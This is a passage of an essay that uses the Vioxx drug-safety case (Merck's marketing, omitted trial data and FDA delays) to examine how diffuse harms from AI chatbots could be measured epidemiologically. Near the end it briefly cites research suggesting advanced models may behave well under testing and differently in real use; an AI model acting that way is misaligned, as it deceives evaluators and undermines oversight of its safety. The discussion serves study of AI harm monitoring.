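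The placebo-controlled trials that Ross and colleagues pooled give later dates, and the split changes with them:

| Evidence accepted as sufficient | Date | Detection lag | Action lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled arthritis trials | December 2000 | 19 months | 45 months |
| Placebo trials, borderline result | June 2001 | 25 months | 39 months |
| Placebo trials, clearer result | April 2002 | 35 months | 29 months |
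| APPROVe alone | September 2004 | 64 months | A few days |

Kweder told the Senate that APPROVe was the first trial to show a difference from placebo. If only that result counts as evidence, there was no delay.

The date from which to measure the delay also depends on the action. The trials justified a prominent warning by the end of 2000, and the FDA approved a weaker one 15 months later. The case for withdrawal was strong by about April 2002, at least for someone who could see all of Merck's data, which leaves an action lag of 29 months. Merck is still partly to blame if a later date is used, because it slowed the accumulation of evidence by leaving some trials unpublished and not starting one designed to measure the risk.

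### Selling the naproxen explanation

Merck's scientists had the idea behind the naproxen explanation before they saw the VIGOR results. In November 1996 they were discussing the possibility that Vioxx would look dangerous compared with painkillers that stop platelets clumping. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist and former Merck consultant, described these discussions in testimony published in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). The early date makes it more likely that they believed the explanation. But Psaty told the same hearing that Merck's scientists had expected even aspirin to prevent only 25 to 30% of heart attacks, far too few to explain VIGOR.

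Singh also described emails from early 1997 in which Merck scientists considered excluding people with weak hearts from a trial so that heart problems would not show up in the results. One of them warned that if the trial barred aspirin, patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks, which would "kill the drug". Merck did bar aspirin from VIGOR, accepting that risk, but it also excluded patients with recent heart trouble.

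After VIGOR, Merck's sales representatives had to answer doctors' questions about heart attacks. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo to fellow Democrats on a House committee, drew on more than 20,000 pages of Merck's documents. The memo reports that in April 2000, a month after Merck announced the VIGOR results, the company gave its representatives a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card. According to the card, patients on Vioxx were 8 times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on other painkillers, and 11 times less likely to die of any cause.

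The card left out VIGOR and relied on pre-approval trials designed to measure pain relief. It also appears to have overstated the follow-up time. It gave 3,595 patient-years for Vioxx, but an earlier Merck summary described 3,595 patients followed for an average of five and a half months, or about 1,650 patient-years. The cardiovascular death rates on the card were 0.1 for Vioxx, 0.8 for other painkillers and 0 for placebo. If these were rates per 100 patient-years, the Vioxx figure represents at most about four deaths. An FDA reviewer told committee staff that showing doctors such a comparison would be "ridiculous".

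In February 2001 the FDA's advisers voted that doctors should know about the VIGOR heart attacks. The next day Merck told its representatives not to raise the study. If a doctor asked, they were to say they could not discuss it because it was not on the label. Waxman notes that FDA rules did allow them to discuss safety concerns missing from a label. Representatives could also direct doctors to Merck's medical department for a written answer, but its replies gave the same reassuring death rates before mentioning VIGOR.

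In May 2001 Merck issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx". That September the FDA sent the company a warning letter calling this claim "simply incomprehensible" given the results of the VIGOR trial. Merck's representatives kept using the card until the label changed in April 2002.

Waxman had no comparable documents from other companies, so he could not tell whether Merck behaved worse than its competitors. Merck rejects the criticism altogether. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter on the company's behalf, Heinley (2006) stated that Merck's marketing gave "balanced and accurate information" about benefits and risks. That claim is hard to reconcile with a pamphlet on heart safety that left out the largest trial.

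Merck also pressured at least one critic. Singh said that when he kept asking for fuller VIGOR data, he was warned that a senior Merck executive could make life "very difficult" for him. He said the executive also complained to Singh's superiors at Stanford. The threats stopped at once after a colleague wrote to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin. Singh said Merck's scientists had answered his requests promptly ever since and, as far as he knew, had hidden nothing from him.

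### Three missing heart attacks

Most doctors learned about VIGOR from the paper by Bombardier and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. The paper left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. The journal's editors learned of them in 2001, when the FDA published fuller data, but assumed they had happened too late to be included. In 2005, lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000 showing that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors responded with a formal expression of concern.

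Adding the three missing cases changes the count from 17 heart attacks against 4 to 20 against 4, and raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. Curfman and colleagues were more worried about patients without a heart condition that called for aspirin. The paper had suggested that the difference was largely confined to the small group with such a condition. The added cases raise the relative risk among patients without one from 2.25 to 3.00, although the confidence interval (0.91 to 12.78) still narrowly includes 1, which means no effect.

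Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR investigator who did not work for Merck, defended the paper in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the trial's monitoring board had set a cut-off date for counting heart problems, and the three heart attacks came after it. He also argued that a fourfold risk is essentially the same as a fivefold one, and that the journal had known about the cases for almost five years. The journal's editors had found that someone deleted cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before submission, but Schnitzer said the deleted table was empty.

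Schnitzer was then working on a rival painkiller for a company that had a deal with Merck, but he is right that three more cases hardly change the overall result. The cut-off for counting heart problems is harder to defend. It came before the one for stomach problems, by about two weeks in his account and closer to a month according to the journal's estimates of patient-years. Researchers running a drug safety trial should not stop counting one kind of harm while still counting the harm the drug is supposed to prevent. The editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that the paper should have covered heart and stomach problems about equally.

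The omission probably did little to delay the FDA, which had the complete data, but it did more to mislead doctors, who had to wait until 2001 for the full count.

### The monitoring boards

Trial investigators normally don't know which patients are taking which drug, so a separate board examines the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Merck paid the members of VIGOR's board. One of them, the British rheumatologist Alan Silman, said in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* that in retrospect the board "probably didn't have all the information we needed". He has not since served on a board paid for by a drug company.

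The board's chairman, Michael Weinblatt, signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. The board had held its last formal meeting by then, but some patients were still taking the trial drugs. Weinblatt said he had no conflict of interest because the board had completed its task. There is no evidence that the money changed a decision, but a chairman who expects further work from a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

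Merck's Alzheimer's prevention trial, which enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild memory problems, had no monitoring board. A smaller one-year trial enrolled people who already had Alzheimer's.

Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from the lawsuits to compare what Merck knew about deaths in these two trials with what it told the FDA. In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted deaths among everyone assigned to each group, including people who had stopped taking their pills. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. It found that patients on Vioxx had 2.99 times the placebo group's risk of dying (1.55 to 5.77). The report that Merck sent to the FDA three months later used different rules:

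| Trial | Deaths in April 2001 analysis (Vioxx / placebo) | Deaths in July 2001 report to FDA (Vioxx / placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed one-year trial | 13 / 3 | 14 / 8 |
| Continuing prevention trial | 21 / 9 | 15 / 9 |
| Total | 34 / 12 | 29 / 17 |

In the continuing trial, Merck left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient's last dose, which removed six deaths from the Vioxx group and none from the placebo group. In the completed trial, it counted deaths up to three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Counting later deaths can be reasonable, but both changes made Vioxx look safer, and Merck made them when it already had the April analysis.

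Even the milder figures concerned the FDA. In December 2001 it asked whether the trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about the extra deaths and thought it ethical to continue. Merck replied that there was no safety board, that it had not told the ethics committees, and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial ran until 2003. Another 20 people assigned to Vioxx died, compared with 12 on placebo.

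Merck denied wrongdoing. American Medical News (2008) quotes its statement that the charges were "false, misleading or lack context". KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* reports that company representatives said Merck had later given the FDA the revised data. Psaty and Kronmal agree that Merck submitted the intention-to-treat data in 2003, but say it included no detailed analysis or comment. Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck.

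Vioxx may not have caused all the extra deaths. In the prevention trial, 11 people assigned to Vioxx and one assigned to placebo died more than 48 weeks after stopping treatment, and it is not obvious how the drug would have caused deaths so much later. Clotting events in the Alzheimer's trials were also about equally common in the two groups. But if the drug were harmless, a difference in deaths as large as the one in April 2001 would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand trials. That was a good reason to show the figures to someone independent, even if Merck believed Vioxx was not responsible. Psaty and Kronmal think a safety board would have stopped the trial early, partly because patients on Vioxx were also more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

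### A trial for the sales department

Merck had funded and recruited patients for another trial, ADVANTAGE, which compared Vioxx with naproxen in people with osteoarthritis. *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) concluded from internal documents that the trial's real purpose was to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx around the time of its launch. The paper found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled its data, and that the company had hidden this from the patients, the doctors running the trial and the ethics committees. Merck then tracked how many Vioxx prescriptions the participating doctors wrote, according to NEJM Clinician.

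Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of the paper that reported the trial's results, said that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and that the company wrote the first draft. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes him and reports that Lisse's paper left out some deaths. Asked about one disputed death, Lisse said he had relied on the cardiovascular data Merck gave him.

A Merck scientist, Jonathan Edelman, replied in a statement quoted by the trade magazine MM+M that ADVANTAGE did have scientific objectives. He said that Hill and colleagues had relied on a limited selection of documents and confused the company's research and marketing departments. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the documents give an incomplete picture, and some members of the group had worked for people suing Merck. A trial can also serve both scientific and marketing purposes. ADVANTAGE did produce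 useful safety data, as the FDA's reviewers found a trend towards more heart attacks on Vioxx in the trial. But Merck was evidently able to organize a large trial quickly when it had a commercial reason.

### What the delay was worth

Merck sold $2.5 billion worth of Vioxx in 2003, or about $48 million a week. A trial designed to measure the heart risk would have cost money and might have ended those sales. Singh cited a *New York Times* report about a slide from a meeting of Merck's senior executives. According to the slide, there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study" and the implied message was "not favorable". One slide does not prove why Merck decided against the trial, but the sales department clearly had input into the decision.

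Merck's penalties for Vioxx were large, but they came years after the sales and were hard to predict in 2001. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, a little less than two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the American injury claims, and in 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million to settle a US government investigation. The Pharmaceutical Journal puts Merck's total revenue from Vioxx at about $11 billion and the reported cost of litigation by 2014 at nearly $6 billion. These figures do not show whether the drug made money overall, because revenue is not profit.

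It is also hard to hold a company liable in court for diffuse harms. If a drug multiplies the risk by *RR*, the share of users' heart attacks that it caused is (*RR* − 1)/*RR*. This share is 50% for a doubled risk and 29% for the increase of about 40% in the placebo trials. At 29%, 71 of every 100 users who had a heart attack would have had one anyway, and nobody can tell which 71. A jury in an injury case usually has to decide whether the drug more likely than not caused the plaintiff's heart attack. With a relative risk below 2 and no other evidence, every plaintiff would lose, even though the drug injured 29 of every 100.

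Real cases are more complicated because patients differ in their doses and other risks. But Merck did win most of the cases that went to trial. According to Chemistry World, it won four of five in federal courts and seven of 11 in state courts before it settled.

Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee that Merck had an "almost insurmountable conflict of interest" in deciding whether to withdraw Vioxx, and that independent reviewers should make such decisions. The FDA was supposed to be the independent reviewer for Vioxx. AI developers have the same conflict as Merck when they judge evidence of harm from their own products.

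### Twenty-two months to change a label

The FDA took 22 months to change the label after it received the VIGOR results, and negotiation with Merck explains only part of that delay. The agency took about eight months to bring the results to its advisers and another eight to produce a draft label, dated 15 October 2001. The dispute with Merck then lasted six months.

The draft warned doctors to use Vioxx with caution in patients with a history of heart attack, angina, high blood pressure or heart failure, and it gave the fivefold difference in heart attacks. Merck wanted to move this information from "Warnings" to the less prominent "Precautions" section and to add reassuring data on clotting events from the Alzheimer's trials. The FDA objected at first that those trials were not finished. In February 2002 the FDA also proposed a graph showing how the gap between Vioxx and naproxen widened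 with longer use.

Merck got most of what it wanted in the new label, which put the heart findings under "Precautions", included the Alzheimer's data and omitted the graph. The label also described the significance of the heart findings as "unknown", and Merck then told its representatives to point this out to worried doctors. The FDA refused, however, to include the pre-approval data from the Cardiovascular Card. Singh complained that the label presented the Alzheimer's trials as reassuring about the heart without mentioning that almost twice as many patients had died on Vioxx. According to Graham, the new label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

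The FDA gave way partly because it legally needed the manufacturer's agreement to change the label. Its main alternative was to start proceedings to take the drug off the market, which was hard to threaten credibly in a dispute about wording. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) blames the agency for not requiring Merck to prove that the drug was safe. But in most cases the FDA had no power to order a new trial of a drug it had already approved. It could have publicly asked for one, and Merck would have found that difficult to ignore.

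Kweder defended the agency's record, telling senators that the withdrawal "resulted from FDA's vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". That cannot be true of APPROVe, which Merck started four months before the FDA received the VIGOR results. The FDA did insist on careful monitoring of heart problems in Merck's later trials, but that is a much smaller achievement than requiring the trials.

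### The reviewer and his agency

Graham, the FDA scientist who led the California study, blamed the agency's structure. Its Office of New Drugs approved medicines and also decided what to do if they later proved dangerous. His own Office of Drug Safety could study the danger but not act on it, so it had to persuade the people who had approved a drug that something was wrong with it. The FDA's funding also favoured approvals. Drug companies had paid fees since 1992 to speed up the agency's reviews, and until 2002 it could not spend those fees on monitoring drugs already on sale.

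In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference poster that concluded doctors should not prescribe high doses of Vioxx. He testified that his superiors pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the poster. The head of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he revise the conclusion because the FDA was not planning to warn against high doses. At a meeting on 22 September a senior manager from his own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew the drug eight days later.

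Kweder described the same events as ordinary scientific review. She said that colleagues had questioned the study's methods, that the label already advised against long-term use of the high dose, and that Graham had changed his conclusions "voluntarily". She also noted that the FDA had helped pay for the study and that Graham did not submit a full draft report until 30 September. On the eve of the hearing, the FDA reportedly called him "a maverick who did not follow Agency protocols". Grassley answered that Graham's immediate supervisor had called the work "an excellent study".

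In both accounts, staff from the office that had approved Vioxx objected to a safety finding, and its author then softened it. Whether this pressure mattered is less clear, because it came in the last two months of a five-year delay. The same structure may have slowed the FDA in 2001 and 2002, which would matter more. The long wait before the agency drafted a label suggests this, but a separate safety office would still have lacked the legal power to impose one.

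Graham also criticized the FDA's standard of proof. The agency protects patients by approving a drug only if there is strong evidence that it works, but he said it then treated the drug as safe until someone could show with 95% certainty that it was not. He compared this to leaving your umbrella at home when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. His statistics are slightly wrong, because a P value of 0.05 does not mean that a drug is 95% likely to be harmful, but his main point is sound. A mistaken warning about a painkiller usually does much less damage than a missing one, so it makes little sense to require as much proof for a warning as for approval.

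### Should Merck have withdrawn Vioxx?

Merck defends its overall conduct by saying that it tested Vioxx in about 10,000 patients before approval, monitored its safety while it was on sale and withdrew it voluntarily when a trial showed clear harm. The withdrawal counts somewhat in Merck's favour, because the company gave up one of its best-selling drugs within days and without an order from the FDA. British regulators investigated whether Merck had withheld data and concluded in 2006 that there was too little evidence to prosecute.

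Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who testified for patients in two Vioxx trials and helped write the paper on ADVANTAGE, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that he had seen no sign in Merck's emails that anyone meant to harm people. He thought Merck's staff believed in the drug, and that companies need independent analysts to correct such enthusiasm. Enthusiasm seems a better explanation than a deliberate plot, and if so, hiring more honest people would not have solved the problem.

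Krumholz would have preferred Merck to release all its data and let patients decide, rather than withdraw the drug. Silman, the former board member, also opposed complete withdrawal. He pointed out that diclofenac, an older painkiller that may carry a similar risk, stayed on the market with advice to use it cautiously.

In February 2005, the FDA asked 32 outside advisers whether Vioxx should be allowed back on sale. They agreed unanimously that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but voted 17 to 15 to allow it. Some patients got relief from Vioxx that they did not get from other painkillers, and the alternatives also had risks. A week later, the *New York Times* reported that ten of the advisers had financial ties to companies that made such drugs. Those ten voted 9 to 1 for Vioxx, while the others voted 14 to 8 against its return.

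The ties are a good reason to distrust the majority, but eight advisers without ties also voted to allow the drug back. They accepted that the harm was real and had seen the same evidence as the 14 without ties who voted against it, but the two groups disagreed about how much risk a patient in pain should be free to take. Merck never put Vioxx back on sale.

### What Congress changed in 2007

In September 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which gave the FDA new powers. The agency can now require a company to study a serious risk after approval if spontaneous reports and active surveillance are not enough to assess it. It can also order a label change. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or object, discussions normally last at most another 30 days, and the FDA can then impose its own text. The law also required companies to register most drug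 trials and post the results, which makes it harder to leave unfavourable ones unpublished.

Fines for disobeying the FDA are capped at $10 million in a single proceeding, which Merck earned from Vioxx in about a day and a half. The FDA's main leverage is that a company that refuses to comply can no longer legally sell the drug. Congress did not create the independent safety office that Graham, Singh and Psaty wanted.

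Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that the FDA required or companies promised in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, just over half were complete and a fifth had not started. The law's requirement for active surveillance produced Sentinel, which has been more useful for testing suspected harms than for discovering new ones.

The gout drug febuxostat shows what the new powers can do in a case like Vioxx. Trials before approval had hinted at extra heart problems, so when the FDA approved the drug in February 2009, it required the manufacturer to run a large safety trial. The trial enrolled 6,190 patients with gout and heart disease and compared febuxostat with an older drug. The FDA announced preliminary results in November 2017. During the trial, 4.3% of patients on febuxostat died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 3.2% on the older drug.

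In February 2019 the FDA added a black-box warning and restricted febuxostat to patients who could not take the older drug or did not benefit from it. This was a much stronger response than the 2002 Vioxx label, and it came 15 months after the preliminary results, rather than the 22 it took for Vioxx. But by then febuxostat had been on sale for ten years, almost twice as long as Vioxx. More than half of the patients in the trial had stopped taking their assigned drug, and in 2020 a European trial of similar size found no increase in deaths.

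## What would have to be measured to find a diffuse harm from AI

In 2021 the physician Peter Embí proposed that hospitals monitor their algorithms much as regulators monitor medicines, which he called algorithmovigilance. In slides for a US government advisory committee, Embí (2024) defined it as evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the "adverse effects of algorithms in health care". His original commentary responded to a study of ways to remove bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression. Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) reports his argument that nobody would give patients a new drug without checking that it was safe and effective. He thought algorithms were often more complicated to check than drugs, because their effects also depend on who uses them and how they fit into a clinic's work.

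Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, picked out five drug-safety practices that hospitals could adapt:

1. Keep evaluating a system after approval, with data from other hospitals and later years.
2. Let anyone who deals with the system report a suspected "adverse AI-system reaction".
3. Describe systems and incidents in standard terms, as MedDRA does for side effects.
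4. Work out whether the system caused the problem. Doctors can stop a drug and restart it to see whether a reaction goes away and comes back. Engineers can rerun a case under the same conditions and then test each component.
5. Tell doctors and patients about the known problems.

These practices work well for a system that reads eye scans, because a reviewer can compare each reading with the right answer, but much less well for diffuse harms. A chatbot could raise the rate of depression among its users without producing a single reply that a reviewer would mark as an error, so there would be no incident to report, describe or rerun. Only the first practice could find such a harm, but Balendran and colleagues mainly apply it to accuracy, bias and effects on clinical work, not to people's health months later.

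### A 10% increase among 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and raises their risk of some condition by 10%, a relative risk of 1.1. If 1% of comparable non-users develop the condition each year, the formula that Graham and colleagues used for Vioxx gives 100 million × 0.01 × 0.1, or 100,000 extra cases a year. That is within the range they estimated for Vioxx in the United States over its whole time on sale. The assumed number of users is modest, since OpenAI claims more than a billion (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

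About 1.1 million users would develop the condition each year, and a million of them would have developed it anyway. A school counsellor responsible for 200 users would see one extra case every five years.

By the same formula as for the Vioxx trials, a one-year trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to detect the difference, which would make it 40 times the size of VIGOR. The difference would be roughly 1,790 cases among chatbot users compared with 1,630 in the comparison group.

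Health records could cover enough people far more easily. The sequential test described for Vioxx would typically cross a threshold of 4 after about 83,000 person-years, which 100 million users accumulate in about seven hours. But if analysts underestimated the background rate by about 9 per cent, a harmless chatbot would produce the same result as this harmful one. With so many users, chance is a minor problem. The main difficulty is estimating the expected number of cases to within a few per cent.

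To do that, an investigator would need the same kinds of measurement as for Vioxx:

| | Vioxx | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Prescriptions and days' supply | Accounts, messages and time spent, plus AI that people meet without choosing to |
| Outcome | Heart attack, which hospitals code fairly accurately | Depression, dependence, poor decisions and others, some without an agreed definition |
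| Comparator | Placebo, another painkiller or past use | Non-use, another chatbot, an earlier version or whatever people did before |
| Dose | Usually 25 or 50 mg a day | No agreed unit |
| Product | The same molecule for everyone | Different replies for each user, from a model that changes |

### Who is exposed, and to what

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between ambient exposure, which is the pollution in the shared air, and personal exposure, which is what one person takes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use a system, such as asking a chatbot for advice. Ambient exposure comes from the algorithms that rank news, assess insurance claims or determine who waits longest in an emergency department, so someone who has never opened ChatGPT can still have a lot of it.

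Even personal exposure is hard to count. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the company acknowledges in its own study that it may double-count people with several accounts or devices. If a company counted 120 million users when it had 100 million, an analyst would expect 1.2 million cases of the condition, and the harmful chatbot's 1.1 million cases would look like a benefit.

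The developer's count also leaves out people who use its model through another company's app. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app through which people used OpenAI's GPT-4. The app's maker receives the data on how they use it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so there may be no central record of its use.

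Some AI products have better denominators than others. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates incident rates for self-driving cars by dividing the number of incidents by the miles the cars drive in California. For deepfakes, it divides by the number of stars that programmers give to software projects on GitHub, a much weaker measure because stars reflect programmers' interest rather than the number of fakes or of people who see them.

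A chatbot also varies during a study, because it adapts its replies to each user and its developer may replace the underlying model several times. Parikh and colleagues point out that this breaks a standard assumption of epidemiology, that everyone in the exposed group gets essentially the same treatment. In VIGOR, by contrast, everyone in the Vioxx group received the same 50 mg dose. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that in the EU and UK, a company needs approval before making a major change to a licensed drug.

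Suppose one version of a chatbot raises the risk by 40% and is used for three months, and the versions used for the rest of the year are harmless. A study of the chatbot over the whole year would find an average relative risk of 1.1. Its count of extra cases would be correct, but the average would suggest a mild, constant harm that no version caused. By the time the study was published, the dangerous version would no longer be in use.

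Changing versions also make it harder to pool studies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) lists living systematic reviews, which researchers update as studies appear, among the ways to monitor medical AI after launch. These are similar to the cumulative meta-analysis of Vioxx, in which Jüni and colleagues could combine 18 trials because all of them tested the same drug. But 18 trials of a chatbot over several years might test 18 different products, and someone would have to decide which were similar enough to combine.

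### Choosing an outcome and counting it

The US government's yearly survey of drug use and mental health has a usable definition of depression. SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) counts adolescents who felt depressed or lost interest in daily activities for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and who also had problems such as poor sleep or concentration. Other outcomes are harder to identify. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which examined 185 reports of harm, raters often disagreed about whether a person had delusions. Their kappa score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement.

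Errors of this kind can hide a small increase. For a rare outcome, avoiding false positives matters more than finding every case. Suppose a questionnaire detects 90% of cases of the 1% condition but wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. It would flag 2.97% of chatbot users and 2.88% of non-users. The true relative risk of 1.10 would appear as 1.03, because most people flagged in both groups would be healthy.

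Investigators also have to know which outcomes to look for. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulators usually know where most of the danger lies. They check for liver damage, for example, because the liver breaks down many drugs. Nobody has a comparable list of likely harms for general-purpose AI, and screening hundreds of outcomes would produce false signals, as it does with drugs.

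A partial remedy is to choose the main outcomes before release. For medical AI, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends a monitoring plan, written before deployment, that sets baseline performance, alert thresholds and criteria for returning to an earlier version. Such a plan could miss a harm that nobody thought of, but a company would find it harder to choose a convenient outcome or cut-off after seeing the data, as happened with the 18-month claim about Vioxx.

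### Compared with whom?

The obvious comparison group is people who don't use chatbots, but that group is shrinking. *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (Jungco, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot and about three in ten use one daily. Non-users also differ from users in other respects, such as education. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree.

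Modest differences between users and non-users can produce a relative risk as small as 1.1 even when a chatbot is harmless. If very lonely people have three times other people's risk of the condition, and they make up 27% of users but 20% of non-users, then users will have 1.10 times the non-users' risk. An investigator who measured loneliness well could correct for this, but one who relied on insurance claims would probably have no measure of it. The same imbalance could not produce anything close to the fivefold difference in VIGOR.

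Other people's use may also affect non-users. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may spend less time with a friend who has never used one, and the friend may become lonelier. If this spillover raises non-users' risk by 5% while users' own risk rises by 10%, a study comparing the two groups will find a relative risk of about 1.05. It will underestimate the harm to users by half, miss the harm to non-users, and need about 667,000 people per group instead of 163,000. Comparing whole schools or towns could capture some of the spillover, but a study of 40 towns has much less statistical power than its number of residents suggests.

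Comparing two chatbots avoids some of these problems, since their users may be more alike. But it has the same weakness as comparing Vioxx with Celebrex, because the comparison would show no difference between two equally harmful products. The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A parent deciding whether to allow chatbots needs a comparison with what the child would do instead, which might be sleeping, talking to friends or scrolling through social media. A developer deciding whether to release an update needs a comparison with the current version.

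National trends are a poor substitute for a comparison group. The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2025, according to The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*. Chatbots became popular during those years, so the fall is decent evidence against a very large harm to adolescents in general, but weak evidence against a small one. If two-thirds of adolescents used chatbots and this raised their risk by a tenth, the national figure would be only about one percentage point higher than otherwise, and a six-point fall from other causes would easily hide that increase.

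### Doses without milligrams

The evidence against Vioxx was stronger and came earlier at 50 mg than at 25 mg. For chatbots, an investigator could count messages or minutes as a measure of dose, but an hour of help with algebra is not the same exposure as an hour of confiding in a chatbot at night. Parikh and colleagues propose recording people's access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively and for what purpose they use them, and how much they depend on them.

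The purpose of use may be the most valuable of these. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that more than half of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork and 12% have used them for emotional support or advice. That 12% is a little under a fifth of teenagers who have used chatbots. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of the 1% condition for those who use it for emotional support and has no effect on other users. A study that compared all users with non-users would find a relative risk of about 1.19 and need some 47,000 people per group. Comparing only the emotional-support users with non-users would raise the relative risk to 2 and reduce the number needed to about 2,300 per group.

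It would also be more likely to lead to a useful change, since the developer could alter how the chatbot responds to distress without changing how it helps with algebra. But investigators need to choose the subgroup in advance, as they do the outcomes, to avoid false alarms.

### A study of chatbots and teenage depression

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. It would enrol people aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis. For 12 months, investigators would measure their chatbot use with questionnaires and with software that records which apps they use, because people misjudge their own screen use. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents. Investigators would also record mental health at the start, family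 income and education, social media use and relationships with peers.

The hardest part is separating cause from effect when mood and chatbot use may affect each other over time. A teenager who feels low may turn to a chatbot, and heavy use may then lower the teenager's mood further. If investigators ignore the teenager's mood in month six, they may blame the chatbot for depression that was already developing, but if they simply adjust for it, they may remove part of the harm that the chatbot caused in the first five months.

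A marginal structural model, one of the methods that Parikh and colleagues recommend for such exposures, handles this by weighting people. Suppose that among teenagers in a low mood, 80% use the chatbot heavily the next month and 20% use it lightly. Each heavy user gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each light user gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Among 100 such teenagers, the 80 heavy users then count as 100 people, and so do the 20 light users. After the same weighting at every level of mood, low mood no longer predicts heavy use, and investigators can compare the two groups without adjusting away the effects of earlier use. This works only if they have measured mood and every other important cause of heavy use, because an unrecorded breakup, for example, would still confound the result.

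The study would also have to be large. If 5% of these adolescents would have a first episode within a year without chatbots, the study would need about 1,500 people per group to detect a 50% increase and 31,000 to detect a 10% increase, according to the basic sample-size formula. Weighting would raise both numbers. A well-funded team could realistically look for the larger effect. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes, so even a study that could rule out only large harms would be a considerable advance.

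### Where the drug model breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors may prescribe it for others, but the approved uses give a starting point for judging whether the benefits justify the harms. In the VIGOR trial, anyone could weigh the reduction in gut complications against the extra clotting events. A general-purpose chatbot has no list of approved uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules for general-purpose systems tend to be broad but shallow because the systems' many uses share no single regulatory objective.

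An average can therefore be badly misleading. If a chatbot lowers the risk of the 1% condition by 10% for half of its 100 million users and raises it by 10% for the rest, the overall relative risk is 1.0. It prevents 50,000 cases a year and causes 50,000 others. Withdrawing the chatbot would not reduce the total number of cases, but changing it for the people it harms could prevent many of the cases it causes.

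AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* concludes that the drug model works best for specific applications. That seems right, since investigators could test a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression against another treatment. The memo also points out that an AI system often affects people other than the organization using it. An employer benefits from using AI to screen job applicants, while rejected applicants bear the harm. Unlike patients on Vioxx, who knew what they were taking, these applicants may not know that an AI was involved.

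AI may also behave differently when someone is testing it. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as at home, but a model's output depends on its input, which may differ between a test and ordinary use. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell cited research suggesting that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently once in use. A tester may also send only a few short messages, while a lonely user carries on a conversation for months. Both problems are good reasons to measure outcomes in real use as well as in the laboratory. A randomized trial can avoid much of the problem if participants use the chatbot normally and nothing in their conversations marks them as participants.

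The most serious limit of the methods used for Vioxx concerns catastrophes, because they could detect harm only after people had been injured. That was terrible for those patients, but withdrawing the drug protected everyone who would have taken it next. If an AI system caused an irreversible disaster on a very large scale, there might be nobody left to protect.
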